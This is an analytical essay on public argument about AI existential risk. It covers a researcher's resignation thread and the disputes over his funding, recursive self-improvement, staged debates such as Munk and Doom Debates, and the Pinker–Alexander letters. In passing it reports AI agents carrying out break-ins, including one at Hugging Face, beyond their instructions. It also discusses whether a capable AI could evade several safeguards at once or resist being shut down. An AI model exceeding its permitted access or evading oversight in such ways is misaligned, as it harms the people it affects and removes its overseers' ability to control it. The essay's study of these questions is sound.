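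More evidence of organisation appeared on 24 September, when Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that a communications firm called DEY. had been working with Coxon. According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), Pirate Wires had two unnamed sources and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. That day the Fox News host Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he answered "Not at all". DEY. represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and works with the research institute he founded.

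RedState, a conservative site hostile to AI regulation, treats the answer as false. If the sources are right, it was at least misleading. Coxon made a narrower claim to the Washington Post, that no organisation had helped him promote the announcement before he posted it, and an email from the following day doesn't contradict that. Neither he nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that the investigation doesn't show that he made up his warnings. It also reports that the firm's clients have included Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, so they aren't all people who fear extinction.

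So Coxon planned for publicity and had help with it, probably more than he admitted on television. None of this shows that he didn't believe what he wrote, or that anyone directed him to write it. Lambert says researchers who knew him, and knew he intended to resign, vouched for him.

Critics also looked for a financial motive. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He kept his shares in OpenAI. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI until March, wrote that Anthropic should suspend its sale of shares to the public until someone could investigate the claims. But Sacks also argued on a podcast that Coxon had offered only a forecast, with no memo, data or hidden incident. He was right, so it is unclear what an investigation would have examined.

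Some of this interest in Coxon was reasonable. In his most repeated sentence, he offered insiders' beliefs as evidence, so readers had reason to ask who the insiders were and how they had formed those beliefs. Newport, a computer scientist, later took up these questions in a New York Times column. He argued that apocalyptic talk from the labs reflects the habits of the rationalists, an online movement that Yudkowsky founded, and doesn't mean that insiders have seen evidence that others lack. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Singal replies that the oddness of safety advocates is no reason to discount their claims. He discloses that he donates to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI safety. Newport's point weakens the argument from insiders' beliefs, but it has no bearing on whether AI that improves itself would be dangerous, which people can assess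 without knowing anything about Coxon or his friends.

### The argument about self-improvement

Coxon's technical claim is that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. Each generation would help build a more capable one, a process called recursive self-improvement, and people would lose the ability to understand or control the results. In a November interview in The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he said that this process could compress decades of research into months and lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027.

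Lambert answered this argument two days after the thread appeared. He accepts that AI tools already speed up research, but expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which much of the benefit is lost. People still have to build models and decide how an organisation uses its resources, and those steps don't get faster just because a model writes code faster. AI is also superhuman at some mathematics and software engineering but much weaker at intuition and creativity, and Lambert doesn't expect more automated research to overcome the limitations of today's methods. He grants that many of the insiders who predict rapid self-improvement were right about AI's progress when hardly anyone else was, but says this doesn't make their next forecast right.

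The steps that people still do limit how much AI can speed up research. Compressing twenty years of research into six months means going forty times as fast. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the part left to people could take no more than 2.5% of the time that research takes now. If people still had to do a fifth of the work at their present speed, research could go at most five times as fast, and twenty years of research would still take at least four years.

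Joe Benton came closest to replying to Lambert, though he wasn't answering him. Benton had led a safety research team at Anthropic and left shortly before Coxon to join METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In an NBC News interview described by Infobae, he said that he had seen the automation of AI research first-hand, and that it could take the pace of progress from dizzying to uncontrollable. But he can't tell how far automation will go from having seen it begin.

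A stronger reply would concede the losses but deny that they make the process safe. A fivefold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into two, which could be too fast for anyone to test each new system properly or pass laws about it. The share of work that needs people could also shrink as models improve. And an AI that is poor at intuition but superhuman at hacking could do great damage, as Lambert would agree. He thinks attacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks are worth debating, but considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing.

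The disagreement depends mainly on how much of AI research will continue to need people, and for how long. Companies could publish evidence on this, such as how long each stage of building a model takes with and without AI. If human decisions still took up a fifth of the time after several generations of models, that would be strong evidence against Coxon's "months", but it wouldn't settle whether a slower acceleration is safe.

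Some of the other discussion was useful too. Josh Engels, who had left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR, answered the common question of why people couldn't simply unplug a dangerous AI. He told NBC that models run on computer clusters all over the world and that nobody has a central way to shut them all down. Benton added that unplugging AI could become extremely disruptive once hospitals or the power grid relied on it. On the same panel, Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, agreed that the companies had been reckless and disputed only the others' conclusion. All three argued about the systems rather than Coxon's equity.

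### Organised influence on both sides

The argument that money was behind the thread rests largely on grants. amuse on X lists 2025 grant recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy associated with the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, including $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Staff of both groups were among the first to share the thread. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The article concludes that groups that appear independent of Anthropic share its financial roots, but acknowledges that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

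The grants show that some of the earliest and loudest supporters were professionals with a common funder, but they don't show a motive. Tallinn's stake might gain value from rules that hampered Anthropic's rivals, but it would lose value from the slowdown that many of these groups want. Big Technology similarly argues that warnings from the labs would be terrible marketing if they led to pauses just before a share sale. Foundations also tend to fund people who already agree with them, so a grant is weak evidence that the money produced the opinion.

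Johnston looked at the other side, the accounts attacking AI safety advocates. Using AI tools, he collected over 10,000 tweets through keyword searches, identified dozens of these accounts, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One calls effective altruism a "doomer cult", and another ties AI safety to the "woke left". Each rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts linked to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups with ties to the industry, such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. He also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who dismiss talk of danger as hype.

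Johnston sides with the people under attack, and his method can't establish coordination. Independent critics would also have started posting at the same time after a post with 150 million views. He searched for accounts that pushed one particular message, but didn't compare their industry ties with those of other technology commentators. One of his nine lines is the claim that existing liability law could serve in place of new regulation, which is an ordinary policy argument and doesn't belong in a list with "doomer cult". The ties he describes are still worth knowing about, because a reader who sees twenty accounts make the same accusation may take it for twenty separate opinions when several of the people behind them work for connected organisations.

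Political committees have far more money than this posting would require. Everything-PR's *AI PACs Have a Comms Problem* (2026) reports that AI committees spent over $23 million on a single congressional primary before the thread appeared. Everything-PR is written for public relations workers, who are paid to handle communications problems like the one in the headline. That figure is for election spending and doesn't show that anyone paid for posts about Coxon.

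The personal attacks continued into October. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the safety advocates and helps distribute money to causes he believes in, wrote that attacks on people and groups had become the main strategy of those trying to stop the growing support for AI safety. This is one side's impression, but it is consistent with the surge that Johnston found.

### What the thread brought out

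The thread led other people at AI companies to state their views in public. Zeteo listed nine current and former researchers, including Coxon and Hubinger, who had warned about AI risk within 72 hours. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Outsiders could now compare what a company's chief executive and its head of alignment science each believed, and hold both to those views.

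Johnston calls this a preference cascade, in which seeing others voice a view prompts people to reveal that they hold it too, after having kept it to themselves. That may be true of some individuals, but many insiders had already taken a public position. Johnston reports that in July more than 1,000 lab employees had endorsed the idea of pacing AI development, and the thread gave them a far larger audience.

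There is less sign that the thread changed insiders' estimates. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do" hold these beliefs, which implies that they already held them. Coxon did change his mind, but over several years and away from X. He told the Hindustan Times that at OpenAI he had assumed governments would coordinate to slow AI down if they needed to. A friend tried at the time to talk him out of pretraining work but failed. Meanwhile, models improved at mathematics much faster than he had expected.

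Officials reacted quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon when he invited other senators to a private briefing on the dangers of AI. Sanders supports a pause in AI development, so the thread may have given him an example without changing his mind. In New York, City Council speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify on 5 October at a hearing on a package of AI bills, alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Trump, however, dismissed the concern, posting that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

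Big Technology complained that only two opinions were getting through: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such warnings are just marketing for AI companies. Lambert makes a similar point about the first, writing that some of the most extreme views on AI risk were the ones that reached the masses. Fortune's reporter found that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. None of them measured what people saw, and NBC gave time to at least one position that was more careful. But the complaint fits the thread, since Coxon's proposals about agreements between labs are much less famous than his sentence about everyone dying.

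### The summer's incidents

Coxon wasn't the first researcher to resign with a warning. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had been saying much the same for years. Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He argues that by September, the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's results in mathematics had made such a warning more likely to catch on.

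Some of the changes now associated with the thread came before it. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins that summer, about a week apart, both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards, PBS reports. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack also came first. Coxon himself wrote that incidents of this kind had made agreements on pacing between American labs more feasible. When the heads of rival labs endorsed the idea a few days later, the thread may have determined the timing, but the incidents had given them much of the reason. OpenAI's decision in late September to withhold its newest model over safety concerns also followed the thread, but the summer's incidents had already given the company reasons for caution.

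The thread's own effect seems clearest in public attention. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. That year included the break-ins, so the incidents alone had a smaller effect. The thread can't account for all of that week's rise either, because Hubinger's estimate, Kokotajlo's podcast appearance and an essay by Amodei about pacing all came in the same week. The comparison with Leike's resignation suggests that a resignation would have spread much less without such a summer before it, though Leike's also had no estimate like Hubinger's attached to it.

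### October and November

By November much of the attention had returned to Coxon's money. At Stanford on 9 November he called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but said he was keeping them because he liked money. After days of ridicule on social media, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. The promise answers a charge of hypocrisy but does not affect Lambert's objection.

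Anthropic went ahead with its share sale, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. On 19 November Coxon joined protesters outside its offices in San Francisco who wanted a ban on models that can build their own successors. He said that Anthropic should refuse to attempt recursive self-improvement and accused it of planning to start as early as the next year. He said he would have liked to do safety research, but he thought there wasn't enough time and that only political action would slow the companies down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released new models that month, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

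The argument on X did return to substance when critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand power to AI systems once they became capable enough. Amodei replied at length on the platform in late November. In *AI #196*, Zvi disagrees with the critics because he thinks the company has no plan. Hubinger had said as much on the evening of the thread.

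## Staged and recorded debates

The argument about Coxon drifted towards his shares and his publicist partly because nobody had set a question for it. The organiser of a staged debate sets a question in advance, gives each side equal time and appoints a moderator who can call the speakers back to the point. During the event, no ranking formula decides whom the audience hears next. But the speakers still try to win over the audience, and clips of their sharpest lines circulate afterwards on social media feeds.

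### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio spoke for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements. Much of the argument concerned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

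| Speaker | Is superintelligence possible in the foreseeable future? | Would it threaten humanity? |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Yes | Yes, and nobody can simply assume that it will be safe |
| Bengio | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | Yes, through misuse or loss of control |
| LeCun | Yes, though important elements are missing | No, because people will make it docile |
| Mitchell | No | No, because it would have no will of its own |

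LeCun argued, much as he had on Facebook in 2019, that nobody would be stupid enough to build a dangerous superintelligence without knowing how to control it. He added that if bad people misused AI, good people would have better AI, and that too much caution would deprive humanity of the benefits. He compared the chance of extinction from AI to that of being wiped out by an asteroid, which the philosopher Toby Ord puts at around one in a million per century. If LeCun meant a similar figure, his estimate was 100,000 times lower than the 10% that many of his colleagues give.

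Mitchell called the fears "ungrounded speculation". She pointed out that researchers in the 1960s wrongly thought human-level AI was close. She also argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people really want, and that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms such as misinformation and bias. Her point about the 1960s is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI, including those that say something won't happen.

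The two opponents of the motion gave conflicting reasons. LeCun expected superintelligence and thought people would control it, while Mitchell didn't expect it for a very long time. Evidence that it was near would have undermined only her position, and evidence that people couldn't control it would have undermined only his. Because the debate required only a yes or no to the motion, both views counted as a no, and neither speaker had to explain why the other was mistaken.

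### What the vote measured

In a vote before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. In a second vote afterward, support fell to 61% by one account and 63% by another. The Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

That rule favours the side that starts with fewer supporters, because it has more people to convert. If the two teams were equally persuasive and 12% of each camp switched sides, the motion would lose eight points and gain four, falling from 67% to 63%. So one would expect a shift of that size from a draw.

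The second vote was also unreliable. The voting page failed to load in the hall, so the organisers collected votes by email. Nobody has said how many people replied. If nobody changed their mind but opponents of the motion were 30% more likely to answer the email, support would still appear to drop from 67% to 61%.

Even a flawless count would have been a crude measure of the audience's views. The motion didn't say how large a risk must be to count as an "existential threat", so someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably have voted either way. A listener whose estimate fell from 40% to 5% might have voted yes both times. A survey like the one at the Harvard book talk would have detected that change.

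### The missed cruxes

Steve Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's plan for machines with built-in drives, listed ways the two sides talked past each other in the debate. He sides firmly with Bengio and puts the chance of human extinction from AI within 30 years above 50%, but he criticises all four speakers.

The motion didn't specify a date or a kind of AI, but everyone kept arguing about how soon superintelligence might come and whether language models would lead to it. Byrnes writes that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He thinks Bengio came close to conceding that the danger matters only if it is less than 20 years away.

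Speakers also shifted from whether the danger exists to what governments should do about it. These are separate questions. Byrnes, for example, considers the risk very large but was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs. Mitchell's point about distraction also changed the subject, because how much attention extinction deserves depends on how large the risk is, which was the question the debate was supposed to address.

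Byrnes thinks the crux for LeCun is whether a machine built to LeCun's design would obey people. If LeCun agreed that it wouldn't, he would also have to give up the argument that good people's AIs would stop bad people's AIs, because nobody would have an obedient AI.

Byrnes would try to persuade Mitchell, among other things, that nobody can be 99% sure an advance in AI is more than 30 years off. Thirty years before the debate, deep learning was an obscure corner of the field and people bragged about home computers with 8 megabytes of memory. He would also argue that a machine can know what people consider right without being moved by it, as some sociopaths do. This answers her claim that an intelligent machine would understand what we want, because the worry is that it wouldn't care.

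He also thinks she asks for the wrong kind of proof. He argues that if astronomers saw a fleet of alien ships approaching, everyone would take the danger seriously without a validated mathematical model of alien invasions. That seems right, but in his example people have already seen the ships, and in 2023 nobody had seen a superintelligence. Mitchell could agree that people can take a danger seriously without a model and still ask what evidence of AI risk is comparable to seeing the ships.

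It would have been hard to pursue any of this in front of a general audience. To examine LeCun's crux, the debaters would have to go through the design of a machine module by module. One viewer, who was sceptical of AI doom, thought that all the speakers had stayed at an introductory level because the relevant research was too technical for the occasion. He also disliked Tegmark's repeated requests for probabilities, which he thought would annoy outsiders. Asking for a probability is one of the quickest ways to make an opponent's claim precise, but if the viewer is right, a debater who wants votes has a reason not to ask.

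### Bengio and Marcus

In December 2019, Bengio debated Gary Marcus for two hours in Montreal on the best way forward for AI. They disagreed about how to build AI rather than how dangerous it is. Marcus wanted systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, while Bengio hoped to extend neural networks until they could reason.

The argument continued in writing, and Montreal.AI, which organised the event, lists the replies in *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*. Three days after the debate, Marcus published a post-mortem about what he called "the deep learning pivot", and Bengio answered the same day. Marcus replied on 27 December that a research programme is not a set of techniques. Bengio then gave a definition of deep learning, and Marcus wrote about terminology on New Year's Day.

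Bengio and Marcus did disagree, but much of the disagreement was over what "deep learning" means. If it means the techniques people were using in 2019, Bengio's wish to add reasoning looks like a concession to Marcus. If it means a broader research programme, reasoning was the next item on it. Clearing that up took nine days of letters after the event, but it was useful because experiments could address the remaining question of whether a network can learn to reason without its builders putting in the machinery of symbols by hand.

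### Doom Debates

Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur who calls Yudkowsky his biggest influence, hosts a series of recorded debates called Doom Debates. He usually debates his guests himself, but he looks for the points their disagreement depends on, and guests usually have an hour or two to make their case.

One of the earliest debates was between Shapira and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student and alignment researcher. It took place on Twitter's live audio service in October 2023, and Shapira later published the recording as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. Pope argued that developers had probably solved alignment already, by training models to imitate people and by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the second method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Shapira put the chance of doom by 2040 at about 50%, mainly because he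 thought AI developers would soon stumble on systems that could work out how to achieve almost any goal, and that nobody would know how to steer them.

Both men tried to find the crux, a term Shapira explained to listeners. They spent roughly half an hour on whether human intelligence rests on a general-purpose algorithm. Shapira compared Pope to someone surveying the Earth a million years ago who sees fish trained to swim and beavers trained to build dams, and concludes that no species will ever go to the moon. Pope said he wouldn't have made that mistake. Forty-nine minutes in, they turned to whether this disagreement mattered for p(doom) at all.

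It probably matters whether a model's abilities come mainly from its training data or whether a general algorithm can emerge in training. In the first case, developers can see roughly what the model will be able to do and adjust their safeguards as they go. In the second, the model might suddenly become good at things nobody trained it to do. The question is therefore a plausible crux for Pope. Shapira could still worry about gradual progress, since safeguards can fall behind even when progress is slow.

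Shapira says that Pope's knowledge of machine learning forced him to update his position. No one reported a similar effect after the Munk Debate. Shapira doesn't say how much he updated, and when he gave his 50%, he added that he had no particular reason to prefer it to 10% or 90%, so even a considerable change could fall within his original uncertainty. Pope had said at the start that he didn't expect to change his mind, because he had read Yudkowsky's arguments and found them unconvincing.

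Editing also made one of Pope's claims sound more certain. In his opening statement, he said that alignment was "basically solved", immediately corrected himself to "probably", and described unknowns that could make the problem very hard. The trailer at the start of the video includes his first wording without the correction.

By 2026 other researchers had moved toward Pope's view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. Both shifts are far larger than any recorded at a staged debate. Transformer attributes the new optimism to technical developments, such as models absorbing human values from text and improving in small steps, but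 argues that some of the biggest problems remain unsolved. The break-ins that came to light that summer also gave the pessimists new evidence.

Later episodes have varied the format. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, Shapira (2026) describes a conference in Berkeley in June 2026 where he defended three claims for 15 minutes each against a queue of challengers. Audience members could remove a challenger if half of them raised a flag. He argued that vastly superhuman AI is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal outcome.

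Splitting the case up like this helps to find a crux, because it shows how much each claim matters. Suppose someone gives the first claim a probability of 70%, the second 60%, and the third 50% if the second is false. The total risk is 0.7 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 56%. A challenger who proved that alignment will succeed would only reduce it to 35%, because the third claim would remain. A challenger who halved the probability of the first claim would reduce it to 28%. But the nine challengers shared 45 minutes, or about five minutes each, and a slow, correct argument would have been the first to attract flags.

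The clearest crux in the series came from the cybersecurity expert Zack Korman, a guest in Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. Korman expects AI to cause serious harm short of extinction, after which people will have a chance to stop it. He told Shapira that he would need persuading that the harm would be irreversible by the time anyone noticed. Shapira replied that he couldn't see anyone at the AI companies with a stop button. They were then both discussing whether people could stop a harmful AI in time. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in bear on that question, because investigators can establish how long the agents ran before anyone noticed and how hard they were to stop.

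That episode also included an ideological Turing test, in which someone tries to state the opposing view well enough that its supporters would accept it as their own. The exercise, which tests whether each side has understood the other's argument, took about six minutes of an episode that ran more than two hours.

A point named as the crux of a debate may not be one. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Shapira talks with the governance researcher Stephen Casper and labels the idea that intelligence might have a fairly low ceiling as the crux. The label makes sense for p(doom), because Casper is relatively unworried about rogue superintelligence. But he already supports a pause in AI development because he fears a few companies gaining enormous power, so changing his mind about the ceiling might not change his position on policy.

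In *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Shapira makes clear that the series depends on viewers' donations and asks for more. That gives him a reason to keep his audience entertained and perhaps to avoid straying too far from its views. He has sometimes hosted debates between others, including one between Tegmark and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, on whether to ban the development of superintelligence until there is a consensus that it can be done safely.

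### Gleave and Habryka

FAR.AI, a research organisation, staged a debate called "Are Current AI Safety Techniques Enough?", which Shapira listed as background for an October 2026 episode. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, debated Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. The question is narrower than the Munk motion, and evidence could come closer to settling it, but "enough" has the same weakness as "threat", because techniques might be enough for the models of 2026 and hopeless for a superintelligence.

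It isn't clear whether the two found a crux, but Gleave's known position suggests where one might be. Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety* describes him as cautiously optimistic about "defense-in-depth", the use of several imperfect safeguards together. If five safeguards each miss a fifth of dangerous actions and fail independently, only about one action in 3,000 gets past them all. If they all miss the same actions because one trick defeats all five, one in five gets through. An optimist and a pessimist could agree about how good each safeguard is but disagree about whether a very capable AI would find such a trick. Researchers can look for one in present models by attacking the safeguards together, though a more capable system might find tricks they missed.

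At a conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving looked for their disagreements by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), each held his hand higher the more he disagreed. Yudkowsky began with his view that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement less than a minute and a half into the event. They then spent much of the 90 minutes on a single technical subject, scalable oversight.

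Another way to do this is to write the argument out beforehand. *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* presents one side's case as numbered steps, starting with the claim that the key concepts in alignment are complex and abstract. An opponent can then reject one step and accept the rest. Neither method needs an audience.

### A judged debate with money at stake

A dispute about another dangerous technology, virus research, produced a much more demanding format. Rootclaim, an Israeli company that calculates probabilities for contested questions, had concluded that the COVID-19 virus most likely escaped from a laboratory. It offered to bet money that it could defend its conclusions in a debate. Peter Miller, who had studied the subject independently, accepted and argued that the virus had spread from animals at a market in Wuhan.

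Miller and Rootclaim's founder, Saar Wilf, debated for a stake of $100,000 in three sessions totaling about 15 hours, and also submitted written material. Both sides had accepted the two judges, who had scientific training. The judges questioned the debaters and explained their decisions in writing. Both ruled for Miller in early 2024.

Rootclaim did not change its conclusion. It objected that live debate rewards the speaker who can recall details fastest, and that the judges had handled the probabilities badly. The first objection has some merit, because a well-prepared speaker can raise a point that takes an opponent hours to check, although separate sessions gave Wilf time to prepare answers. The second is harder to credit because Rootclaim had agreed to the judges, but it could still be true, and there were only two of them. If each had an independent 70% chance of being right, they would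 agree 58% of the time, and when they agreed they would be right 84% of the time. But they heard the same speakers, so a misleading argument could have fooled both.

The format did well on most of the five tests. The speakers had to answer each other's points because judges would notice if they didn't, and the sessions were long enough to reach details such as where the first known patients lived. The stake also discouraged people from defending positions they didn't believe, though less so if they were rich enough to afford the loss. But a $100,000 stake excludes most researchers, who can't risk that much, and it discourages speakers from conceding points because doing so could lose them the money. Alexander's proposed debate with Pinker would have involved much less money, but Pinker declined it as a "spectator sport".

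If AI caused human extinction, nobody could collect on a bet about it. A judged debate avoids this problem because it pays out on the judges' decision. However, this gives debaters a financial incentive to persuade the judges, whether or not the judges are right.

The deeper difficulty is that judges have few past cases to draw on when the subject is AI risk. The pandemic had already started, and the judges could use earlier outbreaks and laboratory accidents to estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if the virus came from a market and if it came from a laboratory. If judges tried the same with the Hugging Face break-in, one side might say that it was three times as likely in a world where AI is very hard to control as in a world where it is manageable. An observer who gave the dangerous world a 10% chance would then raise it to 25%. The other side might say that early accidents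 are equally likely in both worlds, which would leave the observer at 10%. There are no past superintelligences to show which ratio is right, so the judges would mostly be choosing between the speakers' intuitions.

A verdict on whether AI will cause extinction would therefore look more authoritative than it was. Judges could do better with narrower questions about things that have already happened, such as whether the agents in an incident knew they were exceeding their instructions, or whether a published test shows deception. They could also rule on the argument itself, for example by deciding whether Pope answered the example of the beavers, even though they can't know whether Pope or Shapira is right about 2040.

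## Written venues: letters, forums and journals

Steven Pinker refused to debate Scott Alexander on stage but kept arguing with him in writing. People who argue in writing can check a claim before answering it, and years later readers can look up what each of them said. Pinker and Alexander had already left such a record in 2022, when they disagreed about a much narrower question than extinction.

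### Would bigger models stop making silly mistakes?

In 2022 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote fluently but often failed at simple reasoning, and Gary Marcus collected its failures. In one example, someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and the model fails to give the right total. Alexander argued that larger successors would get such questions right. Marcus thought that size wouldn't fix the problem, because the models predicted words without representing the situation the words described.

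The argument spread from their blogs to a group email. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson names the other participants as Pinker, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He writes that GPT-3's blunders impressed these sceptics more than its abilities did, and that the reverse was true of him and Alexander. Aaronson and Pinker published another round that July. In *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a blogger who followed the exchange sympathised with Pinker and traced his attitude to his research on regular and irregular verbs, which deals with the detailed mechanisms that produce each form. Someone used to that kind of explanation will want to know what mechanism would stop a model from miscounting trophies, and is unlikely to be satisfied by hearing that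 the model will be bigger.

Several predictions from this period are specific enough to check. The table includes a $100,000 bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk that spring.

| Prediction | Who made it | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models will stop failing at problems like the trophies | Alexander, 2022 | Right: GPT-4 could solve them |
| They will go on failing at such problems | Pinker, 2022 | Wrong |
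| AI probably won't "improve exponentially" | Pinker, 2023 | Nobody can score it without an agreed measure |
| In 2029, AI will still fail at three or more of five tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | Marcus, 2022 | Open |

Pinker's entries come from Alexander's 2026 letter to him, so his opponent chose them. But Pinker has conceded the general point that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which relays a report by The Decoder.

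The result is weaker evidence of why the models improved. Once a failure becomes famous, a company can train its next model on that very question, so a fair test needs new questions of the same kind. Alexander doesn't rely only on the famous failures, though. He says that GPT-5 could solve even harder problems, and that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved Navier–Stokes, a mathematical problem about the flow of fluids. But OpenAI changed its training methods as well as the size of its models between GPT-3 and GPT-6. So although Alexander was right that the errors would go away, the record doesn't show that size alone removed them, which was the part that interested Marcus.

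### The challenge and the letters

In 2026 the argument started again on X, this time about whether AI would kill everyone. On 20 September Alexander posted that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. In another post he accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that Alexander and his allies fear AI only because they are male, and that nobody can trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles".

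Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that staged debates force a complex issue into two sides, reward zingers and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He had taken part in only one, which the writer Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate, and which Pinker's side won. Like Alexander, he liked bets, but he thought people should bet on verifiable predictions rather than on an audience vote.

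Alexander agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but he had wanted one so that he could read Pinker's sentences back to him on stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each. A letter can do that at least as well. In his, Alexander goes through Pinker's statements about language models since 2019. Readers can look up the originals, which a theatre audience couldn't do, and Pinker has time to check whether a quotation is fair before he answers it.

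Alexander promised to address Pinker's four arguments in order. One was that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow until it becomes omniscience. Pinker sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he didn't have to make any more philosophical claim than that. He also cited evidence from psychology, Pinker's own field. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as a general factor, *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and Alexander argued that AI models show one too, since the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets. He concluded that we should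 assume by default that each generation will be better than the last. He granted that progress will eventually level off, but said nobody has a compelling reason to expect that at any particular point, such as just before AI reaches human level.

This is a strong answer to anyone who says that intelligence is too vague a word to use, or that progress is about to stop. But if nobody can say where the curve will level off, it might level off before AI could overpower everyone. The evidence about *g* also doesn't address the second half of Pinker's argument. Even a brilliant chemist has to wait for an experiment to finish, and how much such waiting would slow down a superintelligence is a separate question.

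According to IT之家's summary, Pinker also complains that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. His main example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that consumes everything, including human bodies, to make more paperclips. Alignment researchers discussing an earlier statement by Pinker found this argument frustrating because it overlooks instrumental convergence, the idea LeCun and Russell had argued about on Facebook. But one of the researchers fairly asked which widely read introduction to the idea an outsider like Pinker could have been expected to find.

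The letters were more careful than the posts, but they were still hostile. Pinker apologised for any inadvertent offence and called Alexander's integrity inspiring, but stood by his claim that most of the scenarios are preposterous. He said that an attack on an idea isn't an attack on a person. That defence covers "preposterous", but it wouldn't excuse a remark about anyone's sex or lifestyle. Pinker said Alexander's accusation about such remarks puzzled him. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said he would impugn Pinker's honour after dealing with the arguments.

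Pinker answered in November. His opening section, titled "Really? Really?", begins with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which an AI creates a world without poverty and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three without giving dates. The criticism is fair, because nobody could ever prove an undated estimate wrong.

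He then supplies a misleading date himself. He writes that 2027, only about six weeks away, was the authors' most likely year when they published the scenario. That was their most likely year for AGI to arrive, and the passage Pinker quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. The most likely year can also have a low probability. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive then. Pinker does mention that the authors' medians were later.

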